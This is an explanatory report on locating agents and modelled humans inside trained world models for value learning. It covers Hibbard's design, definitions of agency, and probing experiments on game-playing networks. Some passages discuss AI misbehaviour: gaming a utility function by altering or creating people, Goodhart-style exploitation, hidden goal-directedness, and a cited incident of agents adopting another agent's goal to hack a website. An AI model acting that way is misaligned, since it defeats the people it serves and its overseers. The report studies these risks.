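# Locating agents, and representations of other agents, inside trained neural world models

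## Learning a world model first and human values second

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what happens next in its environment. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do with the rules of chess, or a neural network can learn one from data. When the environment contains people, the model has to predict them too, which is easier with some internal record of what each person wants and believes. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, look for such records. They also look for search inside a network, meaning a process that generates possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and chooses based on that evaluation.

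Part of the interest comes from value learning, the idea that a machine should work out what people value from evidence instead of being given a finished list of rules. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) that this plan is circular. Human values are so complicated that learning them accurately takes a powerful learner, but a powerful learner is safe only if it already has the right values.

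Writing the values down by hand would avoid the circularity, if people could do it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), a book-length treatment of the same design, describes an experiment that suggests they can't. Men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the photograph they had turned down. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage overtook those built on linguists' rules.

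### Hibbard's two stages

Hibbard's solution was a two-stage value learner that first learns a world model, then infers human values from the humans in that model, and only then acts on those values.

The first stage does nothing but model. Its input is an interaction history h, a record of actions and the observations that followed them, and its output is the program that best explains the record:

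λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) ρ(q), taken over all programs q

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the actions. If the observations were 1, 0, 1 and q outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The other factor, ρ(q), is the program's probability before any evidence. Hibbard sets it at 4 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Each extra bit therefore cuts ρ(q) to a quarter, so a longer program must fit the history better to reach the same product. "Argmax" means the program with the largest product.

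A finite computation can find that program. A program that simply stores the whole history as a table reproduces it with probability 1, so if the program is n bits long, its product is 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program has a smaller product, however well it fits the history, so the search can stop at n bits. For any sizeable history, there are still far too many candidates to search, and in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), a look back at the design, Hibbard conceded that nobody could compute it in practice.

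The first stage needs a history that includes actions to learn how the world responds to them. Letting it act would bring back the danger, so many separate machines act in its place as surrogate agents. These surrogates are safe and have roughly human ability, and they converse with people while the first stage records. In the 2014 version, each surrogate talks to only one person so that none of them builds a model of society.

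Hibbard argues that the modelling stage then cannot gain by misreporting. Its score depends only on h and q, and h is complete before the computation begins, so no report can raise the score. This argument applies to a machine that computes the formula exactly, but not to a trained network that approximates the formula and may contain other processes. The design also makes the strong assumption that safe, human-level surrogates are available.

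The second stage acts. Its designers compile an explicit list of the humans alive when it starts. For each possible future, the agent asks the model of each listed person to rate that future between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so a person's rating is an average over the answers the modelled person might give. The ratings feed a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with a higher number for a more preferred one:

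u = [f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(rₙ)] / n

Each r is one listed person's rating, and f is a concave function that rises more and more slowly as r increases. If f(r) = r(3 − r)/2, for example, raising a miserable person from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising a contented one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The agent therefore gains more by helping the people who are worst off. It weights each future by its probability under the model and picks the action with the highest expected total, counting later utility slightly less than earlier utility.

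Two details block obvious ways of gaming the score. The ratings come from models of people as they are at the start, each of whom explores a simulated future through an interactive display. If future people gave the ratings, the agent could raise its score by altering them until everything pleased them. The list of people is also fixed at the start, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by creating new people who are easy to satisfy. Hibbard offers no proof that these measures rule out every unintended behaviour. He also acknowledges that a modelled person explores a future without living in it, and that real human preferences violate the conditions under which a utility function can represent them.

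This method doesn't require anyone to search the model for agents. The designers' list specifies who counts as a human, and the channel through which the surrogates talked with each person is also used to question the model of that person. The agent has to run the model from chosen internal states and compute probabilities over what follows, but nobody has to understand what those states mean. Hibbard avoided explaining human behaviour from the model's internals because, he writes, "Humans do not know how to do that task." His companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, also avoids interpreting the internals. It proposes to recognise particular people in a simulation by matching descriptions, images or sounds of them to the model's output.

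### The host network and the agents it models

In practice, a trained neural network replaces the exhaustive search over programs, and the problem of finding agents inside the model returns. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights to improve its predictions, but it does not label any of them "human". A network trained on video, game records or web text has no separate channel for each person, and what it has learned about one person may be scattered across many layers and mixed with what it has learned about everything else. A user can ask a language model to answer as a described person, but whether the answers reveal that person's values is a separate problem. Other proposals would infer a utility function from whatever inside the model generates the person's predicted behaviour, which requires locating it.

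Networks trained to act raise the same difficulty as networks trained to predict. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Game-playing networks are therefore a sensible place to look for world models. But the theorem does not guarantee that the model occupies an identifiable part of the network, let alone that each of the other players is represented in a separate part.

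Anyone studying a trained network has to distinguish its own computations from its representations of other agents. The host network is the trained network under study, and a modelled agent is a person, player or character whose behaviour it predicts or represents. For example, a network trained to predict the moves of chess beginners may represent a beginner's plan for a clumsy attack, which belongs to the modelled agent. The network may also search through possible continuations because this improves its predictions, and that search belongs to the host. The beginner is trying to win, whereas training has shaped the host to predict the beginner's moves accurately, including the blunders.

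The value learner needs the modelled agent, because a person's values can appear only in the network's representation of that person. A search by the host may be harmless if it serves only prediction. If the search selects outputs by their effects on the world, the first stage is doing more than modelling, and Hibbard's argument for its honesty no longer applies. An investigator might also mistake the host's own objective for the human's and install it in the second stage.

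Language models blur this boundary because an agent they model can take over their behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a network trained to continue human writing learns to imitate people, who have goals, so a prompt can evoke a character whose implied goal then shapes the text. These goals don't have to come from the operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal supplied by another AI agent, to hack the website Hugging Face.

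*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, the current design most similar to Hibbard's first stage. Scientist AI's world model weighs theories much as Hibbard's formula weighs programs, by their fit to the data and by a prior that shrinks exponentially with length. But it averages over the plausible theories, while Hibbard keeps only the highest-scoring program. The difference matters when two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that an action will hurt someone, because a rule that keeps a single theory may discard the one that predicts harm.

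LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, warns in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed. Scientist AI's training therefore does not reward the predictor for the effects its predictions have after deployment. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the training data is also labelled with sources and contexts, so that the predictor treats a person's claim or goal as an observation about that person, which it can assess without adopting. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues mathematically that agency will not arise inside such a predictor, but acknowledges that someone could still use it to build an agent. These measures and arguments concern the predictor itself, so even if it were perfectly disinterested, its users would still have to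 locate its representations of people.

### Five requirements

Reading human values out of a neural world model would work only if all of the following held.

1. The network represents humans as separable units. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the optimistic case, that learned world models will tend towards a module of their own, built from consistently formatted parts that match concepts people recognise. The opposite is easy to imagine. A network could predict a crowd quite well from pooled regularities, with nothing in it that corresponds to any one member.

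2. Investigators can find the units without being told where they are. In a small game the researcher knows who the players are and can check every answer. A model of a whole society comes with no answer key.

3. Investigators can tell a modelled human's goals from that human's beliefs and habits. Someone who walks past a well may not be thirsty, may think the well is dry, or may simply take that path every day. The problem already affects AI training that relies on human ratings, and Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did in order to interpret the evaluator's feedback. *Math for AI safety* asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either one in an AI system. It develops two candidate accounts, the agent as a maximiser of utility and the agent as an active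 predictor, and finds that they share much of their mathematics.

4. Investigators can pick out the intended person. A network trained on web text has learned to predict nearly everyone who wrote it, along with the characters they invented. Hibbard's designers could write a name on a list; here someone must connect the name to the right representation.

5. The reading survives further learning and optimisation. Hibbard's acting agent relearns its world model periodically, perhaps at every time step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, warn that an explanation validated at one checkpoint, a saved stage of training, may not hold at another, since internal features drift and a capability can persist while different components come to carry it. Optimisation is a separate threat. An agent that hunts for futures with high scores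 on a slightly wrong utility function will tend to find the futures where the error is largest, an instance of what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Most of the evidence on these requirements comes from experiments on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input. A toy network illustrates what the main methods can and cannot establish.

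Ann twice walks down a corridor with a red door at the left end and a blue door at the right, and makes the same choice both times. The network receives her first walk and predicts the first step of her second. It computes two activations, a and b, which both equal +1 if she went to the red door and −1 if she went to the blue one. The last layer computes a score for "left", s = 3a + 0b, and converts it to a probability. A score of +3 means a 95 percent chance that she steps left, and −3 means 5 percent. The activation b is a leftover copy that nothing later in the network depends on.

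A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from activations. A probe trained on a identifies Ann's door every time, and so does one trained on b. So a successful probe shows that a fact can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues list further problems. A probe may pick up something merely correlated with the fact, and a sufficiently flexible one may work out the answer by itself, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels. Probes also need labelled examples, so they are little help in finding a person nobody has thought to look for.

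Activation patching tests whether the network uses an activation to make its prediction. The researcher runs the network on a blue-door walk but replaces a with its value from a red-door walk. The score changes from −3 to +3, and the prediction flips from right to left. The same swap on b changes nothing. The size of the change in score measures how much the output depends on the patched activation, at least for that pair of inputs.

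In an ablation, the researcher removes a component or its signal to see what the network can no longer do. Setting a to zero makes the score zero, and the network's predictions about Ann become no better than chance. Setting b to zero does not hurt its performance. In larger networks, finding no effect is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a component, because a second pathway may carry the same information and compensate for the missing one.

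Steering means adding to activations, or changing them, to push the output in a chosen direction. A common method takes the average activations on red-door walks, (1, 1), and subtracts the average on blue-door walks, (−1, −1), to get the vector (2, 2). Adding this vector to a blue-door walk produces (1, 1), and the network now predicts left. The intervention works even though the half of the vector that shifts b has no effect on the prediction. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism, and caution that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

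The activation a represents a habit of turning left, although the evidence so far also fits the label "Ann wants the red door". The probe reads a, patching and ablation show that the prediction depends on it, and steering along it changes the output as expected. No experiment with the doors in their usual places could have revealed the habit, but swapping the doors between Ann's two walks does reveal it. After a first walk to the red door, a is still +1, the score is still +3, and the network still predicts a step to the left, towards what is now the blue door.

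## What makes part of a world model an agent

In the corridor example, an activation that looked like Ann's wish for the red door actually represented a habit of turning left. To find agents in a trained network, an investigator needs a rule for distinguishing the pursuit of a goal from habitual behaviour or the motion of a falling stone. The main candidate rules began as accounts of whole systems, such as animals and machines. To apply them to a modelled agent, the investigator must first specify which part of the model to test.

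### Explaining by goals or by mechanism

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether a system is an agent depends on which kind of explanation works for it. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system from its parts and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes the system is rational and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. Nobody can predict a chess player's move from her neurons, but knowing that she wants to win rules out most of the legal moves.

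*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this criterion to current AI systems and takes the usefulness of describing them as agents to be good evidence that they are agents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that behaviour alone cannot distinguish agency from mimicry. That objection matters less for a modelled agent, which is already an imitation. The value learner needs the network's model of Ann to contain the goal that explains what Ann does, but the model doesn't have to be a genuine agent.

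Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into a calculation. A device explanation maps inputs straight to outputs, for example "when there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and predicts the actions that best achieve it, with some rate of error. The observer averages over many explanations of each kind to get two numbers, D and A, the probabilities that the device and agent explanations give to the observed behaviour. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

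P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the cell ahead and their own last move, and the agents had four possible goals, one per balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

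On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation was much more probable than the alternative if agents could switch goals partway, but much less probable if they couldn't. The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer includes, which is why Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses a consistency check instead of comparing competing explanations. A system passes if its internal states can be read as beliefs about hidden facts and it acts optimally on those beliefs for some goal. The check suits interpretability because it depends on the system's internal states, but a faithful model of a person would often fail the optimality condition.

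### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right, and 0.3 by going left. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, it is an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

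The same kind of experiment can distinguish an agent's goals from its means. The experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects, then changes how the variable behaves. If the agent still responds, it cares about the variable for its own sake. Swapping Ann's doors was a simple test of adaptation, which the modelled Ann failed.

What counts as an agent depends on which variables the experimenter puts into the causal model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the real goal is missing from the model, their procedure labels the goal's causes as goals instead. They also analyse a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. This design counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. When a robot is helping a person get what that person wants,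 the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A system that relies on the procedure to learn people's values might fail to tell apart two parents who both want their child to be well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the causal models but measures agency by degree, based on how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering. It is also unclear how to separate a goal from a more detailed version of itself, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that a score reflects only how well a formal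 model fits the system. This is a problem for a value learner if models that fit well imply different preferences about the future, as they would for a player who only wants to win and one who wants to humiliate the opponent.

### Counting the policies that do as well

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy measures how hard it would be to match an agent's results by chance. For a policy π and a utility function U,

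g(U, π) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

Here π′ is a policy drawn at random, and U(π) is the expected utility of π. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π, then g is 10 bits. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) defines a version for agents that are part of the physical universe. Tamsin Leake's summary of Kosoy's work, *PreDCA*, explains the measure in plainer terms.

Suppose an agent makes three moves, each to the left (L) or the right (R), and that all eight policies are equally likely. On the goal "end as far right as possible", RRR has a score g of 3 bits, because it is the only policy in eight that ends three steps to the right. On "end right of the start", RRR scores only 1 bit, because RRL, RLR and LRR succeed too. RLR also scores 1 bit on that goal, but it scores 3 bits on "make exactly the moves RLR", because no other policy achieves it. Every policy gets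 the highest possible score on the goal of making exactly its own moves, so using g alone would mean attributing to RLR a goal that merely restates its behaviour.

A preference for simple goals corrects this. Each goal U gets a weight proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Assume each goal about the final position takes 2 bits to describe. The copying goal takes 5 bits, 2 to specify that the goal is a list of moves and 3 to spell out the list.

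| Policy | Goal | g | K(U) | g − K(U) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | End as far right as possible | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| RRR | End right of the start | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| RLR | Make exactly the moves RLR | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1/4 |
| RLR | End right of the start | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |

On g alone, the copying goal is a better explanation of RLR than "end right of the start" by 4 to 1. With the simplicity weight, it is a worse explanation by 2 to 1. The highest value of g − K(U) across goals also indicates how agent-like a policy is. For the goals considered here, that value is +1 for RRR and −1 for RLR.

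The correction works for longer policies too. A goal of copying 20 patternless moves gives 20 bits of g but takes at least about 20 bits to describe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) argues generally that a goal of following one particular policy is about as complex as the policy, which leaves a net score of roughly zero or less.

Patterned behaviour is harder to deal with. A stone sliding right for 20 steps behaves in a way that only about one in a million random policies would match, and "always step right" is a short goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours short programs. "Always step right" is then a common policy, so the stone scores only a few bits. RRR would lose most of its 3 bits too, because they depended on the example making all eight policies equally likely.

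### Four test cases

The definitions disagree on which of these are agents: a thermostat, a chess engine that searches, an imaginary lookup table that stores a good move for every chess position, and biological evolution.

| | Thermostat | Lookup table | Chess engine | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Borderline | Agent, if "it wants to win" predicts its moves | Agent, for the same reason | Agent, where "more offspring" predicts which traits spread |
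| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Agent, since the goal is far shorter than the table | Agent, unless the device explanations include search programs | Agent, if that goal predicts better than fixed rules do |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its designers | Not an agent without its compiler | Agent, if changes to the game reach its search | Agent, since different traits spread when conditions change |
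| Kosoy's g | Depends on how random policies are drawn | Same as an engine that plays the same moves | High, unless short search programs are common | High for reproductive success |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its rule ("if the room is too cold, start heating") is about as short as its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). Its g can be very large. If a random policy flips a coin at each of 100 temperature readings, it matches the thermostat with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives a g of 100 bits. When short programs are common, g falls sharply, because the thermostat's rule is a short program.

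Kenton and colleagues imagine reversing the heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat that was already installed would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. For the same reason, they generally do not count a trained network with fixed weights as an agent, although its training process is one.

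The lookup table matters most when we try to read values from a world model. Definitions based on behaviour cannot distinguish the table from an engine that plays the same moves. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues argue that "it wants to win" describes the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without a search, far more simply than a list of its weights does. But if the rules of chess changed so that being checkmated won the game, the lookup table would keep giving the same moves, which suit the old objective. A network might likewise represent a person as a large store of responses that predicts their behaviour well in familiar situations. A value learner has to evaluate unfamiliar futures, so it needs the representation to pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

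A later form of g can give a strong chess engine too low a score. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replaces the count of random policies with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well, minus the length needed to describe the goal and the agent's prior beliefs. A commenter objected that very strong optimisers can have short programs. An engine that tries every continuation consists largely of the rules of chess, which the description of the goal also contains. The subtraction leaves little more than a general search routine, so the engine gets a low score even though it plays superbly. Kosoy agreed, called this version a toy model, and expects a realistic one to take computing time into account.

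### A detector for goals

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-step method that uses g to build a two-stage value learner for a single person, the operator. The method assumes an AI like EfficientZero, a game-playing system that searches for good actions using a learned world model.

1. Train the world model only to predict observations.
2. List the computations running inside the model, and use a classifier to keep those that look like the operator's policy.
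3. Score each candidate policy on many utility functions. To calculate g, replace the candidate with random policies inside the model and count how often they do at least as well, allowing for uncertainty about the state of the world.
4. Weight each utility function by its simplicity and by g.
5. Once the resulting estimate of the operator's utility function is good enough, attach a search that picks actions with it.

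Hibbard's agent asks each modelled person to rate futures. This design instead infers what the operator wants from how effectively the operator's policy achieves various things. It doesn't assume that the operator is perfectly rational. If someone who wants to be healthy sometimes skips the gym, the detector can attribute the lapses to a lower g rather than to a complicated goal with an exception for each one. The two weights may need different strengths, which Gillen and colleagues suggest tuning on simple test agents whose goals are known. They also suggest penalizing candidates with very high g, because humans are competent but far from perfect. They implemented only a very small example, with short lists of possible policies, goals and environments.

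The detector would find too many agents. Gillen and colleagues expect it to detect chess bots, evolution and even thermometers, with higher g and simpler goals than humans, so raising the threshold would remove the humans first. The model might also contain powerful hypothetical agents with harmful goals. The classifier in step 2 would have to exclude all of these, and choosing the right human would still be a separate problem.

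Step 2 has a more basic problem. To compute g, the investigator has to replace one policy in the model with another, but Gillen and colleagues concede that nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations running in a neural world model. In the comments they consider searching through subnetworks, or through pairs of regions in activation space, and admit that neither is practical. A network with only 300 units has more subsets of units than there are atoms in the observable universe.

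Besides finding the right subset of the network, the investigator must know which activations encode what the modelled person sees and which encode what the person does, so that a replacement policy receives the right inputs and the rest of the model responds to its outputs. If the network predicts that person partly from what it has learned about people in general, removing the person's policy may disturb its predictions about everyone else. Random policies also produce behaviour unlike anything in the training data, so the model may predict the consequences incorrectly.

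Another commenter doubted that g would still be useful if these problems were solved, because an investigator who could list the agents in a model could see which one becomes active when the operator appears on camera and read off its preferences. The reply was that g measures how well a computation achieves goals, whatever its structure. It could therefore pick out the agents from a long list of candidates, even in a model whose concepts are nothing like ours, though someone would still have to produce the list.

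### Which programs are running

Kosoy and Appel's theory starts from a joint hypothesis about the state of the physical world and the outputs of all programs. A mathematical operation called the "bridge transform" converts this into a statement about which programs the world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Leake's example is a program that tests whether a huge number is prime. If a different answer would have changed anything in the world, then something in the world is running that test.

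The transform also handles partial evidence. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain program outputs 1 or 0. A lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.2 probability of being lit and at least a 0.1 probability of being dark, so 0.3 of the total probability can be explained without the program. The remaining 0.7 depends on the output, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7.

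The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small detail that depends on the program. In the original theory, an agent can therefore never consider it worse for more computations to be running. This makes death the worst possible outcome for a purely selfish agent, yet people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has since removed the restriction with new definitions.

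Kosoy proposes combining the transform with a measure of agency to make an "agent detector", which would take any hypothesis about the universe and return the agents in it. But the hypothesis must state how the physical world depends on the outputs of programs, and nobody knows how to translate a trained network's weights into such a hypothesis. Activation patching is the nearest practical equivalent, but the researcher has to choose which activations to change.

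## What networks trained on games represent about the board and the players

Activation patching works only if the researcher knows which activations to change and what effect to expect. Board games make both easier, because the rules determine the position after every move and the researcher can check what they decode from the network against the actual position. Researchers can also study what a network learns about the players by comparing networks trained on games between people trying to win with networks trained on randomly generated moves.

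### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, called Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next square in games written as lists of squares, without being given the board or the rules. Its main training set contained 20 million games.

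In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on discs that may have changed colour several times, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Training strengthens internal computations that reduce prediction errors. An up-to-date record of the board reduces these errors in every game, including games the network has never seen.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, failed, but more flexible non-linear probes recovered the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the black and white labels. They found that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), which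 a linear probe can detect.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose one activation, m, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and another, t, is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the network has all the information. "Mine" and "theirs" are also more useful to the network, because they make the rule for a legal move the same on every turn. Using these labels, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes classified 90.8 percent of squares correctly at the first of eight layers and 99.5 percent from the sixth onwards.

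Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this record by adjusting the activations until the probes showed a slightly different position, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Nanda and colleagues got the same control just by adding vectors to the activations.

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 percent accuracy and without labelled examples. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the network's representation of the board in one game worked almost as well with a probe trained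 on the other game as with a probe trained on the same game. Some move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these sequences, Chawla and colleagues found a signal in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and steering it changed which rules the network applied.

"Mine" and "theirs" only record whose turn it is, not a distinction between self and other. The program that generated the 20 million games picked every move at random from the legal ones. Neither side was trying to win, so the network had no goals, plans or mistakes to learn about. The device explanation of Orseau and colleagues fits these players perfectly, because they follow a single rule, which is to choose any legal move.

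### Skill in a chess network

Li and colleagues also trained a network on 132,921 Othello games between people, but the same methods gave poor results on it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the cause was too little data. He used chess instead, with 16 million human games downloaded from Lichess. The larger of his two networks had 16 layers and learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. Its moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time, and it won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, each had departed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't reciting games from memory.

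Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a network with random weights. Karvonen then chose a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, without changing the written record of the game. If the edit worked, the network would play as though the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. The share was low before the edit mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece.

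The games had real players, and the network had learned something about their skill, which chess measures with Elo ratings (higher is stronger). A linear probe distinguished games in which White was rated below 1550 from games in which White was rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, against 69.3 percent on the random network. The gap was less impressive when Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating, with an average error of 150 points against 215 for a random network. Most players in the data had similar ratings, so even a poor probe could guess fairly well.

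Karvonen also computed a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracting the average over 2,000 low-skill games. Steering the network with this vector changed how well it played against Stockfish.

| Starting position | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

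The second row illustrates the difference between a host network and the agents it models, because the host could evidently play these positions much better than it did. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network represents the players as weak and predicts weak players' moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill.

The skill estimate describes how well someone pursues a goal, much as Kosoy's g does, but with the goal fixed as winning. A strong player who loses on purpose would get a low estimate despite doing exactly what she wants. The estimate also can't distinguish a player who misjudges a position from one who sees the best move but prefers a flashier one. It doesn't contain a plan, although researchers have found signs of look-ahead in Leela, another chess network. Karvonen's probe predicted only White's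 rating, so the result doesn't establish that the network keeps a separate estimate for each player.

Human chess games are poor training data for studying how networks represent goals, because nearly every player is trying to win. A network can predict the moves without representing winning as a goal that a player might or might not have. Players' skill does vary from game to game, so estimating it can help the network predict their moves.

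### The other player in Pong

Learned simulators resemble Hibbard's first stage more closely than Othello-GPT does, since engineers train them explicitly to predict how an environment responds to actions. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced one called IRIS, which generates video-game frames so that a game-playing agent can practise inside the simulation. Given a single frame of the fighting game *KungFuMaster* that showed only the player, IRIS generated four continuations with different numbers and types of opponents. A list of the agents in such a model would therefore depend on which continuation it produced.

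*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and a second simulator, DIAMOND, which produces each frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The games were *Breakout*, which has one player, and *Pong*, in which the computer controls an opposing paddle. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Linear probes located the ball in *Pong* with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. For the ball's horizontal position in *Breakout*, the best scores were 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND.

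Zhang probed for only one fact about the opponent in *Pong*, the vertical position of its paddle. Finding it would be little evidence of what the network had computed, because paddles are easy to read off the screen. In *Breakout*, a probe given only the raw pixels located the player's paddle with an R² of 0.999, but it could not locate the ball at all. Zhang did not probe for where the opponent was about to move or how it responded to the ball. The simulators have to predict the opposing paddle somehow, but these results don't show that they represent it as a player. A more informative experiment would change the ball's position in the activations and check whether the predicted opponent moves to meet it.

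Zhang intervened on IRIS in *Breakout* by pushing its activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But larger pushes in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved in the right direction. The Othello and chess edits were much stricter tests, because the new moves had to be legal on the specific altered board.

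### Does accurate prediction require a faithful model?

Part of the disagreement over these results comes from two uses of "world model". Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal record of the current state, such as the position on a board. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, it means a model of how actions change the state. A network could record the board well and still apply the rules unreliably.

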